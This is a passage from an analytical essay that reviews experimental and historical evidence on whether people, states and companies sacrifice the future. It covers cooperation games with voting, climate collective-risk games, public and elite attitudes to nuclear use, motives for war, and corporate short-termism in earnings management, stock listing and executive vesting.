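Voting worked partly because it raised the number of selfish players needed to ruin a group of five from one to three. If 68% of people are cooperators and groups form at random, only about 15% of groups will consist entirely of cooperators, but about 81% will have at least three. Voting also seems to have changed behaviour. The share of cooperators rose to 88%, presumably because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back. At that share, about 99% of groups have a cooperative majority. Hauser and other co-authors later found that voting helped more than could be explained by its effects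 on players' beliefs and on the distribution of power.

Hauser and colleagues then had only three of the five players vote and take the median of their votes, while the other two chose their own amounts. In one such group the votes were 4, 10 and 10, so each voter took 10. The other two players took 20 and 6, which brought the total to 56, and the pool was lost. When the researchers simulated long games by drawing repeatedly from players' real decisions, 84% of pools survived 15 generations if the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% if it bound only three of the five players.

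The full vote remained effective under harsher conditions. Lowering δ by 0.1 cut a pool's chance of survival by about 5 percentage points. Lowering the safe limit by 10 units, which requires people to give up more to stay within it, cut that chance by about 15 points.

Contrary to the claim about human nature, most players gave up half of what they could have taken, to benefit strangers who could never repay them. Yet the outcome was what a believer in inevitability would expect, because one person in five was enough to cause it. A technology that any single company can release puts society in the same position as the free-choice groups. Making the average person more far-sighted would do little to solve this, because one exception would still be enough.

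The experiment gives only limited support for voting as a remedy. The experimenters imposed the vote and nobody could leave. Among states, getting everyone to accept a binding rule is most of the difficulty, and Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Voting also needs a cooperative majority. If only 40% of players were cooperators, it would save the pool about a third of the time, and there is no particular reason to think that the leaders of competing firms are as generous as the people in this sample. Hauser and colleagues report that, across 128 countries, more democratic countries have more sustainable energy policies, after controlling for income, corruption and other factors, but two broad indexes can be correlated for many reasons.

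The free-choice result also rests on few decisions. Most of the 480 people in that version joined after their pool had emptied and had nothing to decide. Only about 26 groups, or 130 people, ever faced a full pool. It is reassuring that another team, Camerer and colleagues, repeated the work in 2018. FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this repeat and marks it as successful.

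### Disasters that a group can prevent

Hauser's players lost nothing by being greedy, but greed could lose players nearly all their money in the collective-risk game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Students played in groups of six and started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players risked losing all their remaining money.

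Milinski and colleagues set that risk at 90%, 50% or 10%. An equal share of the target is €20 per player, and the table below shows the players' choice.

| Risk if the group misses the target | Each keeps if all give €20 | Each expects if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Only the 90% version is puzzling, because half of those groups failed to prevent a loss that every member had good reason to avoid. When the risk was 10%, giving nothing was the better choice, and when it was 50%, giving and not giving were worth the same on average. The results as a whole therefore don't prove that groups ignore looming disasters, though people often cite them as proof.

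Distrust explains this result better than impatience, which is an unlikely cause because the whole game took place in one sitting. No player could reach €120 alone, so anyone who expected the others to fall short would only waste money by giving. Unequal wealth also creates disagreement over who should pay. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version and added groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer players contributed more than their fair share.

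If distrust causes inaction, talking should help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a 2020 experiment in which groups of 3, 7 and 11 people played a similar game, again with 40 units each and a target the group could meet if everyone gave half. Some groups could exchange only very simple messages about how they felt and what they expected, and this was enough to get them to act.

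Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, added delay to the game. Six players again had to collect €120, and success now earned a further €45 per player. Some groups would receive this money the next day, others would receive it seven weeks later, and for the rest the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which would mostly benefit people not yet born.

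Seven of the ten groups with the next-day reward reached the target. A delay of seven weeks reduced cooperation somewhat. None of the eleven groups playing for the trees succeeded.

Jacquet and colleagues draw a pessimistic lesson for climate negotiations from that last result, but the tree version both delayed the benefit and gave it to somebody else. A perfectly patient but perfectly selfish player would have refused to pay for trees. The seven-week version is a cleaner test of patience, and cooperating in it required little patience. If a group's success depended on one player's €20, that player would have to value money seven weeks away at less than half its face value to refuse. Hardly anyone is that impatient, so doubts about the other five players probably explain much of the failure to cooperate here too.

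The experiment's conditions also made cooperation unusually hard. The players were anonymous, and Jacquet wrote in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* that groups would probably have cooperated more if they had been able to punish one another, build reputations, or win honour and risk shame. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* that players sacrificed more for future generations after a prompt to think about how they would like to be remembered. If a short prompt can change this tendency, it is hardly a fixed law of human behaviour, although the effect of a laboratory prompt may fade long before a climate treaty ends.

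Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked what happens when people don't know exactly where the threshold for disaster is. Suppose ten countries will each lose 15 if their combined pollution cuts fall below a threshold, and each unit of cuts costs the country making it 1. If everyone knows that the threshold is 150, and cuts total exactly 150, a country that cuts one unit less saves 1 but loses 15, so no country will do that. The countries then mainly need to coordinate, and each only needs confidence that the others will do their part.

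Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Cutting one unit less still saves a country 1, but it raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. On average, the country loses 0.15 from that added risk, and all ten together lose 1.5. Each country does better by cutting less, even though this puts all ten in danger, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

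The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Groups usually avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where the threshold lay. The players were presumably just as patient and generous in every version.

This is bad news for restraint in new technologies, because usually nobody can say how much capability is too much. It also suggests that a study showing which experiment would cause an accident might change behaviour more than one showing that the accident would kill ten million people instead of one million.

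### From players to governments and firms

The obvious worry is the small stakes. Hauser's players, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to a dollar more. Hauser and colleagues point out that in other well-known games, online players are about as generous as laboratory players with roughly ten times as much at stake. So a dollar is enough for players to take the game seriously, but even ten times that is far less than a market worth billions. Giving up 50 cents for a stranger shows that selfishness isn't universal, but not what the same person would do if restraint meant closing a factory or losing a war.

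Leaders also differ from the people in these experiments. Milinski's players were students, and Hauser and colleagues kept only people who passed two tests on the rules, about half of those who tried. Leaders had to compete for their positions, and competition may favour people who take more risks or care less about strangers, or it may favour people who can wait. We can't tell which from these games. Surveys of company managers, a different kind of evidence, come closer to answering this.

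Organisations also decide differently from individuals. A board answers to shareholders and courts, and a ministry has rivals, records and successors, all of which are missing from an anonymous game. Reputation could make a real government more careful than a player who will never meet the other five, while secrecy and pressure from rivals could make it less careful.

For these reasons, the differences between versions of a game are more reliable than the percentages within any one version. No one should expect 68% of companies to cooperate, for example. The more reliable findings are that shared pools survived when decisions bound everyone but were destroyed when players chose freely, and that cooperation broke down when the threshold was hidden. Both effects come from incentives that governments and firms also face, though no one knows how large the effects would be outside the laboratory.

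### Public willingness to use nuclear weapons

Researchers studying war describe a hypothetical crisis and ask people what the country should do. Most of this work tests the idea of a nuclear taboo, which the political scientist Nina Tannenwald developed to explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. On this view, people have come to regard nuclear use as wrong in itself, so they don't seriously weigh it against other options. If that is right, making a nuclear strike more useful should barely increase support for it.

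*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that many more Americans preferred a nuclear strike when it was more likely to succeed than a conventional one. Respondents read a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, which the United States could destroy with either nuclear or conventional weapons. Both options would kill about the same number of civilians. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to succeed, rising to about half when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. The paper concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

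The next experiment presented a much harsher case than a site in the desert. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) imagined a war in which Iran had attacked an American warship and a US invasion had stalled. They modelled the scenario on the situation the United States faced in 1945 (Stanford News, 2017). The president could press on to Tehran and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender.

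When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56% of respondents preferred it to the invasion. When it would kill two million, about 48% still preferred it, and around 60% said they would approve if the president went ahead. The famous finding that most Americans would accept killing millions of foreign civilians refers to this approval of someone else's decision, which is easier than choosing the bomb oneself.

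These respondents also had only poor options. In another version, respondents could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a figurehead without political power, much as Japan kept its emperor. Support for the bomb fell, but 40% still chose to drop it and kill 100,000 people, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, a critical commentary on the study.

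People outside the United States also answer this way. Schwartz (2024) ran similar experiments in the United States and India, varying which country would use the weapon. People were no less supportive when an allied or partner country carried out the attack than when their own government did. Schwartz reported in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. American officials, by contrast, had long assumed that foreigners would judge nuclear use more harshly than Americans would. NSC 68, a major US policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that there would be more doubts abroad, particularly in Western Europe.

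None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, and he cautions that this matters. The targets in the Syrian and Iranian scenarios had none either, so respondents could support a strike without picturing one on their own city. The surveys measure how people feel about using nuclear weapons when the target can't retaliate with its own. Although this is a good way to isolate a moral taboo, it is a poor way to predict a war between nuclear powers.

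Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictional stories leave out the politics in which people form their real opinions. Before the 2016 presidential election, they built an experiment around what Donald Trump was then saying about nuclear weapons, so respondents judged a real candidate's statements during a bitter campaign. A voter who would approve of a strike in a two-page story might be persuaded otherwise by opponents, generals or allies in a real crisis, or might follow a favoured politician.

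The newest work suggests that public opinion is less predictable than either side of the taboo debate supposed. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments that began in 2019 and used variations on the Iranian scenario. It examines how political identity, gender and an inclination to punish affect people's choices, and concludes that there is "no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war". That conclusion gives little support to the belief that escalation is inevitable, or to reliance on a taboo. The paper advises caution about assuming that decision-makers will act predictably, or will avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis.

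### Officials in war games

Ordinary citizens don't decide whether to launch, and the records of people closer to that decision look quite different. During the Cold War, the US government had senior officials and military officers act out international crises in games that lasted several days. Teams played the governments involved, argued about what to do and sent their moves to a control group, which decided what happened next. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines the declassified records of 26 of these games from 1958 to 1972.

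The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons whether or not their opponents had them. They wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations and often thought that conventional weapons would be more effective. The result agrees with the historical record. In a review of the study, Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, notes that the historical answer to the question in Pauly's title has been "an almost unqualified no".

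The comparison can't show that elites are wiser or more squeamish than the public, because the two groups faced different questions. Sagan and Valentino gave their respondents two options and told them how many deaths each would cause. Officials in a war game could blockade, threaten, negotiate or wait, and they had no guarantee that a nuclear strike would achieve anything. They also played in front of colleagues, some of whom might decide their next promotion, and they played decades earlier, when the Soviet Union was the main enemy. Researchers would have to give both groups the same scenario to learn how much the choice depends on who makes it.

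Both respondents and officials weighed how useful nuclear weapons would be, which a strict taboo would rule out. Respondents became more willing to use the weapons when they worked better than the alternatives, and officials held back partly because the alternatives worked better. The officials differed in the consequences they considered, some of which would come long after the battle. Their concern about how the world would regard a country that had used the bomb was a concern about the future, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in power see only the immediate advantage.

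The players in these games did not expect to lose a city or a son. In a real crisis, fear might have made them more careful, or anger might have made them less careful. Their reasons for restraint also depended on circumstances. The threat of retaliation restrains people only if their enemy can retaliate, and a preference for conventional weapons lasts only while those weapons are good enough. Small, accurate nuclear weapons that could destroy a buried target with few civilian deaths would weaken the practical objection to using them, and perhaps the worry about reputation.

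## What the record of wars shows about motives and returns

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026), whose definitions most researchers use, counted eight armed conflicts between states in 2025, the most in any year since 1946. There were two in 2023 and four in 2024. The eight included the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Israel and Iran, and fighting between India and Pakistan. The Peace Research Institute Oslo also lists clashes between Thailand and Cambodia and between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

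### How rarely rivals fight

Even the record year involved very few of the world's states. The 193 members of the United Nations make 18,528 possible pairs, and roughly one pair in 2,300 was fighting, even though the program counts any conflict that causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Most pairs have nothing to fight about, so a fairer base rate would cover only rivals, but researchers disagree about which pairs qualify. If 50 pairs are serious rivals, about 16% of them fought in 2025, and if 200 are, about 4% did. The same assumptions give 4% and 1% for 2023.

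Most armed conflict now happens inside countries. In 2025 the Uppsala program recorded 65 conflicts that involved at least one state, the most since 1946, and only eight had states on both sides. Thirteen of the 65 caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, the usual threshold for a war. The 65 conflicts took place in just 35 countries, according to Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026).

The economist Christopher Blattman argues in *Why We Fight* that most enemies "loathe one another in peace" because they would lose too much by fighting. People get the opposite impression because they study the exceptions. In Next Big Idea Club's short digest of the book, Blattman contrasts the American invasion of Afghanistan, which children will learn about for decades, with the 1994 invasion of Haiti, which hardly any of them will. A general had seized power in Haiti, and Colin Powell, who had recently retired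 as America's top military officer, showed him a video of dozens of military planes taking off. Powell told him the footage was two hours old, and the general gave in.

Leaving out cases like Haiti can make almost anything look like a cause of war. Suppose 100 crises lead to 10 wars, and 8 of the 10 leaders who attacked were impatient, as were 72 of the 90 who settled. The proportion is 80% in both groups, so impatience made no difference. Someone who studied only the wars could still mistake it for a cause. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose podcast interviewed Blattman, compares the problem to medicine, where a doctor has to know what a healthy person looks like to understand a sick one.

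Blattman's list of five reasons why rivals fail to settle includes leaders who don't suffer the consequences of war, rewards such as glory or vengeance, uncertainty, commitment problems and misperception, but not impatience.

However, peace sometimes results from a successful threat rather than from restraint. The United States got what it wanted in Haiti by threatening to take it by force. A count of wars leaves out these cases, so it underestimates how often strong states take what they can.

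### What the great powers fought for

If states fight for near-term profit, the desire for wealth should appear often among their motives. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow classified the motives behind 94 wars between 1648 and 2008. Each war caused at least 1,000 deaths and involved at least one great power or a state rising to become one. He used histories, and sometimes original documents, to judge who started each war and why. Some wars had more than one motive, so the shares below are of 107 motives. They come from *The Past and Future of War*, his article on the same data.

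| Motive | What Lebow included | Times | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Raising the state's rank among other states | 62 | 58% |
| Security | Preserving territory, independence or the regime | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | Mostly regaining territory lost in an earlier war | 11 | 10% |
| Interest | Gaining wealth | 8 | 7% |
| Other | Domestic politics, unauthorised attacks, colonial rebellions, Hitler's wars of aggression | 7 | 7% |

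Wealth was therefore a motive in fewer than one war in ten. Most of those wars were in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when governments believed the world's wealth was fixed, so one country could grow richer only at another's expense. Lebow thinks the motive faded once governments came to see trade as good for both sides. Standing was an important motive throughout, and he found it in 21 of 24 nineteenth-century wars.

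This is evidence against the idea that greed explains most wars, but it isn't much evidence about short-termism, because Lebow recorded what leaders wanted and not when they expected to get it. His category of "standing" would include both a king who attacks for the glory of a summer's campaign and a government that wants its country to be respected for a century.

Classifying motives is also a matter of judgement. The historian Geoffrey Blainey doubted that any study of war aims would find useful patterns. Lebow replied that he was studying motives, and that a single aim, such as taking a province, can serve several motives. The distinction is fair, but it makes his task harder, because motives usually have to be inferred, while aims may be written in a treaty or an order. Lebow acknowledged that historians tend to interpret wars to fit their favourite theories. Where historians seriously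 disagreed, he recorded more than one motive. For the First World War he weighted security and standing equally, although he believed that standing mattered more.

Lebow was testing his own theory that standing is the main cause of war. He writes that he favoured other motives wherever he could, to avoid helping his own case, but readers can't check this from the totals. The article also gives two totals for wars (93 and 94) and two for initiators (107 and 120). Errors of this size could not put wealth ahead of standing, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

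Lebow's categories matter more. He puts Hitler's attacks on western Europe, the Balkans and Russia under "other" because he thinks they defy rational explanation. He also puts wars fought for domestic political advantage there, unless the regime's survival was at stake, so the table is a poor guide to how often leaders fight to keep their jobs. Because Lebow recorded only the motives of the states that started wars, he undercounts security, which is usually why the states they attack fight.

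His data also leave out cases of peace, so they can't show how often states that wanted standing avoided war. He did count the years each great or rising power spent in each rank, which helps a little. The most warlike were the powers he calls dominant, such as France from 1659 to 1815 and the United States since 1918. They started a war about once every ten to twelve years, depending on which of the article's counts one uses. About three-quarters of their wars were against weak or declining states. Someone who believes that states take easy gains could reasonably cite this, but would then have to explain why these powers went years without starting a war when there were still plenty of weak states to attack.

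### How often attackers win, and whether conquest pays

Lebow reports that about two-thirds of the states that started wars after 1945 lost them, and that even more failed to get what they had fought for. Of nine wars since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers, the initiators lost eight. The exception was the War of the Austrian Succession, in which Prussia attacked Austria in 1740 and kept the rich province of Silesia. In six of the nine, the initiators had planned a short war against a weaker opponent and had not expected other powers to join.

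Those nine wars make attacking look more foolish than it was, because the list excludes short wars that went to plan, such as Prussia's quick victories over Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. Attackers also do better in other counts. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that, leaving out draws, democracies had won 93% of the wars they started since 1816, and dictatorships about 60%.

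Whether a war looks successful depends largely on when its results are judged. Lebow counts the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a win for the United States because he measures military victory, although he thinks the insurgency that followed turned it into a political defeat. Egypt lost its 1973 war against Israel but later recovered the Sinai Peninsula in a peace treaty. A government that looked only a few weeks ahead would have judged the invasion of Iraq a success and the 1973 war a failure.

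Winning a war is also different from profiting from it. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) examined occupations of industrial societies, including Nazi rule in western Europe and Soviet control of eastern Europe, and concluded that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can extract a great deal. Economic development may help the occupier, since wealth is concentrated in places that are easy to control and people have more to lose by resisting. But a profitable occupation does not make the whole war profitable. Germany took enormous resources from occupied France, but it lost the war and was divided.

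Liberman's examples also come from a time when a country could make most of an advanced product itself. Today a conqueror could exploit oil or farmland more easily than a captured computer chip factory, which would still need foreign machines, materials and customers, and might lose its engineers.

Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz have argued that conquest also becomes less profitable as the conquering country grows more productive, because its soldiers could be doing more valuable work. Suppose that holding a territory takes 100,000 troops and brings in $10 billion a year. If each soldier costs the economy $20,000 a year in lost work, the occupation earns $8 billion. If each costs $200,000, it loses $10 billion.

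Even profitable conquest is often a long-term investment. Suppose a war costs 100 now and the captured territory yields 12 a year for ever, starting next year. With a yearly discount factor of δ, those future payments are worth 12δ/(1 − δ) today. They are worth 228 to a patient state with a δ of 0.95, which would invade, but only 68 to an impatient state with a δ of 0.85, which would not. Impatience favours attack only when the plunder comes quickly and the costs come later.

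If so many attackers lose, misjudgement explains more than greed or haste does. Lebow describes leaders who believed that only war could solve their problems and who coped with their anxiety by denying the risks. They asked subordinates for encouraging reports and ignored warnings. He and his colleagues Janice Stein and Jack Snyder found this pattern in Germany, Austria and Russia in 1914, and in Argentina before it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. These cases went badly, so they do not show how often leaders deceive themselves and win anyway.

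### Leaders who may not be there later

The short-termist argument is much more convincing when applied to the people who run states. A leader decides on war, but soldiers die in it, taxpayers fund it, and a successor may have to end it. The leader could easily care more about the next election or coup than about the country's position in twenty years.

Powell points out that a war can be bad for a country but good for those in power. For example, imagine a dictator who has an 80% chance of being overthrown and jailed if nothing changes. He could start a war that he has a 40% chance of winning. Victory would make him safe, but he would certainly be overthrown and jailed if he lost. He would probably lose the war, but starting it would cut his risk of prison from 80% to 60%.

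Even leaders of secure democracies have made political calculations of this kind. In December 1970 Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, advised President Richard Nixon against pulling out of Vietnam the following year. According to the diary of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Kissinger preferred to leave in the autumn of 1972, so that any bad results would come too late to affect the election. Lebow believes that domestic politics also pushed the Truman administration to send troops into North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's leader, attacked Denmark in 1864 partly to divide his liberal opponents in parliament.

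If leaders often behave this way, those in danger of losing office should start more conflicts. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans tested this in 2003 but found that the greater a leader's risk of losing office, the less likely the leader was to start an international crisis. They also found that a higher risk of conflict made leaders more likely to lose office. In a 2004 study, they found that insecure leaders were less likely to become targets, and that becoming a target had no discernible effect on whether a leader kept office. These findings are hard to reconcile with the popular theory that leaders start wars to rally the public behind them.

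One plausible explanation is that an insecure leader would suffer the political damage from a conflict immediately and might be out of office before the benefits arrived. If so, a short time horizon gives a leader a reason to avoid war, as it did for the impatient state that declined to invade.

In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans later found an important exception. Leaders who faced a coup or a revolt, and might then be exiled, imprisoned or killed, were more likely to start conflicts than leaders who would leave by ordinary means, such as an election. This fits the dictator's gamble, since a ruler who already expects to be jailed has little more to lose from defeat, while a prime minister who expects to lose an election has a comfortable retirement to protect.

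Term limits provide another test because they fix when a leader must leave office. *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) studied 48 democracies with term limits and found that leaders in their final term were more likely to start conflicts than leaders who could run again.

This is consistent with the 2003 result, even though a president in a final term is certain to lose office, because a war can't change when that president leaves. Only a president who could still be re-elected risks losing votes by starting one. On this reading, the desire to win the next election, a very short-term motive, makes leaders more careful about war. The finding could also reflect a long-term motive, because presidents who are about to leave may start a conflict to influence how history remembers them. Zeigler and colleagues compared leaders' situations and did not measure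 how much any of them cared about the future.

Leaders' personal prospects therefore affect decisions about war, sometimes in ways that harm their countries. But a shorter time horizon does not always lead to war. Predicting what a threatened leader will do requires knowing what would happen to that leader after losing office, and whether a war could keep the leader in office.

### Whether anyone can predict the next war

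In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries and that war between great powers has almost disappeared since 1945. If that trend lasts, assuming that humans have a fixed appetite for conquest is a poor way to predict the future. The older record supports him in one respect. According to figures Lebow cites, the great powers were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71% in the eighteenth, and 29% between 1815 and 1914. Human nature can't have changed enough in that time to explain the decline.

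In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller disputed the trend. He found that states started conflicts at a rising rate for most of the past two centuries, with a clear fall only after the Cold War, and that wars had not become less likely to grow very large. In a 2018 study of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset found that new wars began about once every two years on average, at irregular intervals, and that the calm since 1945 was well within what chance could produce. He calculated that the calm would have to last at least another century to count as a statistically clear change. A real improvement could still have happened, because very large wars are so rare that it would take a long time to detect.

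The sizes of wars matter even more for prediction than the trend does. In Clauset's estimates, a war that kills ten times as many people as another is still about 30% as likely. A few enormous wars therefore cause most of the deaths, and an average calculated from the others is nearly useless for predicting the next one. In 2025, too, the war between Russia and Ukraine alone accounted for about 62% of the world's battle deaths.

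Someone could thus predict fairly well that a new war will begin somewhere in the next few years, but have little idea who will fight it or how many people it will kill. Lebow forecast in 2010 that wars among great and rising powers would become much rarer, because winning a war no longer earns a state respect. None of the pairs that Uppsala University and PRIO named for 2025 includes two states from his list of such powers, so the forecast has held so far. But Russia and India are on the list, and both fought neighbours that are not.

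## Whether companies sacrifice the future for current profit

Wars are rare, but companies decide every quarter how much to spend on research, equipment and maintenance, and many publish the results. Researchers can therefore look for short-termism in thousands of decisions instead of a few dozen. They have found fairly good evidence that financial pressure makes some managers cut worthwhile investment, and much weaker evidence that companies in general neglect the future.

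### What executives say they would give up

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives about what their companies might do if profit looked likely to miss its target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said they might cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like. About 55% said they might delay a new project, even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8% said they might change an accounting assumption, such as one about pensions, although this would have done less damage to the business. The survey followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and one executive explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but not its ordinary business decisions.

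The 80% figure doesn't prove short-termism, because the question didn't say whether the spending was worthwhile. Another question described a worthwhile project, which would return 16% a year to a company whose capital cost 12%, with no unusual risk. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if profit would exactly match the analysts' forecast, and at 59% if it would fall ten cents a share below. Even in the second case, about two-thirds of them put the chance at 60% or more, so the result doesn't show that most managers would reject the project, as people sometimes claim.

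To make profits look steadier, 52% would also make a small sacrifice in value, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one. One company with an unexpected gain of $400 million bought financial contracts so that it could report $40 million in each of the next ten quarters.

The executives wanted to hit profit targets mainly to protect the share price and their own reputations. Investors assume that a healthy company can always find another cent or two of profit, so they take even a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one executive said. A manager in this position may cut the research budget even while knowing that it will hurt the company in the long term. A small miss would mean little if no company adjusted its spending to hit targets, but one manager can't make the others stop.

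The stock market can't be the only cause, because executives at private companies gave similar answers. About 86% of them said they would cut discretionary spending to meet a target, and about as many would give up some value for smoother profits. However, only 46 private-company executives answered, and only about a tenth of all the executives approached took part. Graham and colleagues also warn that stated beliefs may not match actions. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, a later article by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, claims that companies destroy more value by chasing earnings targets than the high-profile frauds of the time did. The survey alone can't establish this, because executives described their sacrifices as small, moderate or large rather than in dollars.

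### Listed and private companies

If the stock market causes short-termism, private companies should invest more than similar listed ones. A private company's owners usually run it or watch it closely, and can't easily sell their shares after a bad quarter. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) used American accounts from 2001 to 2011 to pair each listed company with a private one in the same industry whose assets were between half and twice its own.

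The private companies increased their fixed assets by an average of 6.8% of total assets a year, compared with 3.7% for the listed ones. Private companies also responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, they raised investment by about 1.2% of assets, and listed companies raised it by about 0.3%.

Private companies might be more wasteful, or differ in some other way that matching missed. Asker and colleagues therefore looked at companies that joined the stock market without raising new money, so that little changed except who owned them. These companies invested more, and responded more to opportunities, in the five years before listing than afterwards. The researchers also compared industries by how strongly share prices react to news about profits. The difference in responsiveness between private and public companies disappeared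 where prices barely react, because managers there have little to gain by cutting investment, and it widened as prices became more sensitive. This is probably the best evidence in the study, because waste at private companies wouldn't produce that pattern.

The data don't cover research spending. The pattern also doesn't hold for the largest tenth of listed companies, which responded to opportunities more strongly than the private companies did. Most of the listed companies in the matched sample were very small by stock market standards. Asker and colleagues also cite a study by Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan, who found no productivity gains in manufacturers that left the stock market. If short-term pressure had been holding those companies back, one would expect their productivity to improve somewhat after they left.

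Even if the result holds, it doesn't support the claim that impatience is part of human nature. Managers of public and private companies come from the same society but seem to behave differently under different owners. Private companies also made about 53% of American business investment in 2010, so a distortion caused by listing would leave more than half of investment unaffected.

### When the chief executive's shares vest

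Companies pay chief executives partly in shares and share options that they can't sell or exercise until a set date, called the vesting date. An executive who is about to sell gains from a high share price now, even if it falls later. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) compares investment with vesting dates, which boards mostly fix several years in advance. Comparing it with actual sales would be misleading, because an executive who privately expects bad news might both sell shares and cut investment.

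When the amount of a chief executive's equity vesting in a quarter rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between quarters in the data, the chief executive sold about $140,000 more in shares. Growth in the company's spending on research and equipment fell by 0.2% of its assets at an annual rate, or about 11% of the average investment ratio. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic profit guidance in the same quarter, and chief executives concentrated their sales in the days just after the guidance.

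The cuts might have been sensible. Boards could have timed vesting for quarters with little worth investing in, but they would have had to predict those quarters years ahead, and the result held when Edmans and colleagues counted only awards at least two years old. Chief executives could also have been cutting waste, but other measures of efficiency didn't improve at the same time. These tests are indirect, and later share prices can't settle the matter because, as *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) explains, too many other decisions affect long-run returns. Ladika and Sautner provide some independent support, finding that investment also fell when a change in accounting rules led some companies to bring vesting forward.

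The chief executive in this story sells her shares at the higher price and the remaining shareholders bear the loss, so her choice need not reflect impatience. A political leader may similarly gain from a war that harms the country later.

### Profits, research and data centres

In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, replied to critics who had accused American companies of short-termism since at least the early 1980s. If the critics had been right, Kaplan argued, profits should have suffered by then, but they were close to record highs as a share of the economy. Investors also paid high prices for young companies with no earnings, which they would be unlikely to do if they cared only about the next quarter. And if listed companies were ignoring good long-term projects, venture capital funds should have earned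 high returns by investing in them, but their returns since the late 1990s had been unremarkable.

Mark Roe, a corporate law professor at Harvard, makes a similar case in *Missing the Target* (2022). Research spending by American companies has grown relative to the economy. Investment in buildings and equipment has been weaker, but it also weakened in rich countries where the stock market matters less.

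These arguments count heavily against the idea that companies in general focus only on the next quarter's profit. They count less against the milder claim that pressure to hit targets reduces investment somewhat. Profits can be high because competition is weak, and research spending can rise but still be lower than it would have been without that pressure. A loss of a few per cent of investment would not be visible in national totals.

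Estimates of the cost to the economy vary with the method. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, suggested in 2017 that American output might have grown by another $1 trillion over a decade if every company had performed like those it classed as focused on the long term. But its classification relied partly on investment and profit margins in the same years, so some companies may have looked far-sighted because they were doing well. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023), the economist Stephen Terry used a model of the whole economy to estimate that pressure to meet profit forecasts slows growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which would leave output about 1% lower after twenty years.

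In Terry's model, pressure for short-term profit raises the value of companies by about 1% because it restrains managers who would otherwise waste money. Society loses even though shareholders gain on balance, because companies cut research that would also have benefited people outside the company. The largest part of the problem in this model is therefore an externality.

Spending on AI data centres is further evidence against the claim that companies generally sacrifice the future for current profit. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on AI, well before they could know whether revenue would justify it. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion that October although it was losing money. If stock market investors punished every expense that pays off later, these companies would have had to stop spending this way.

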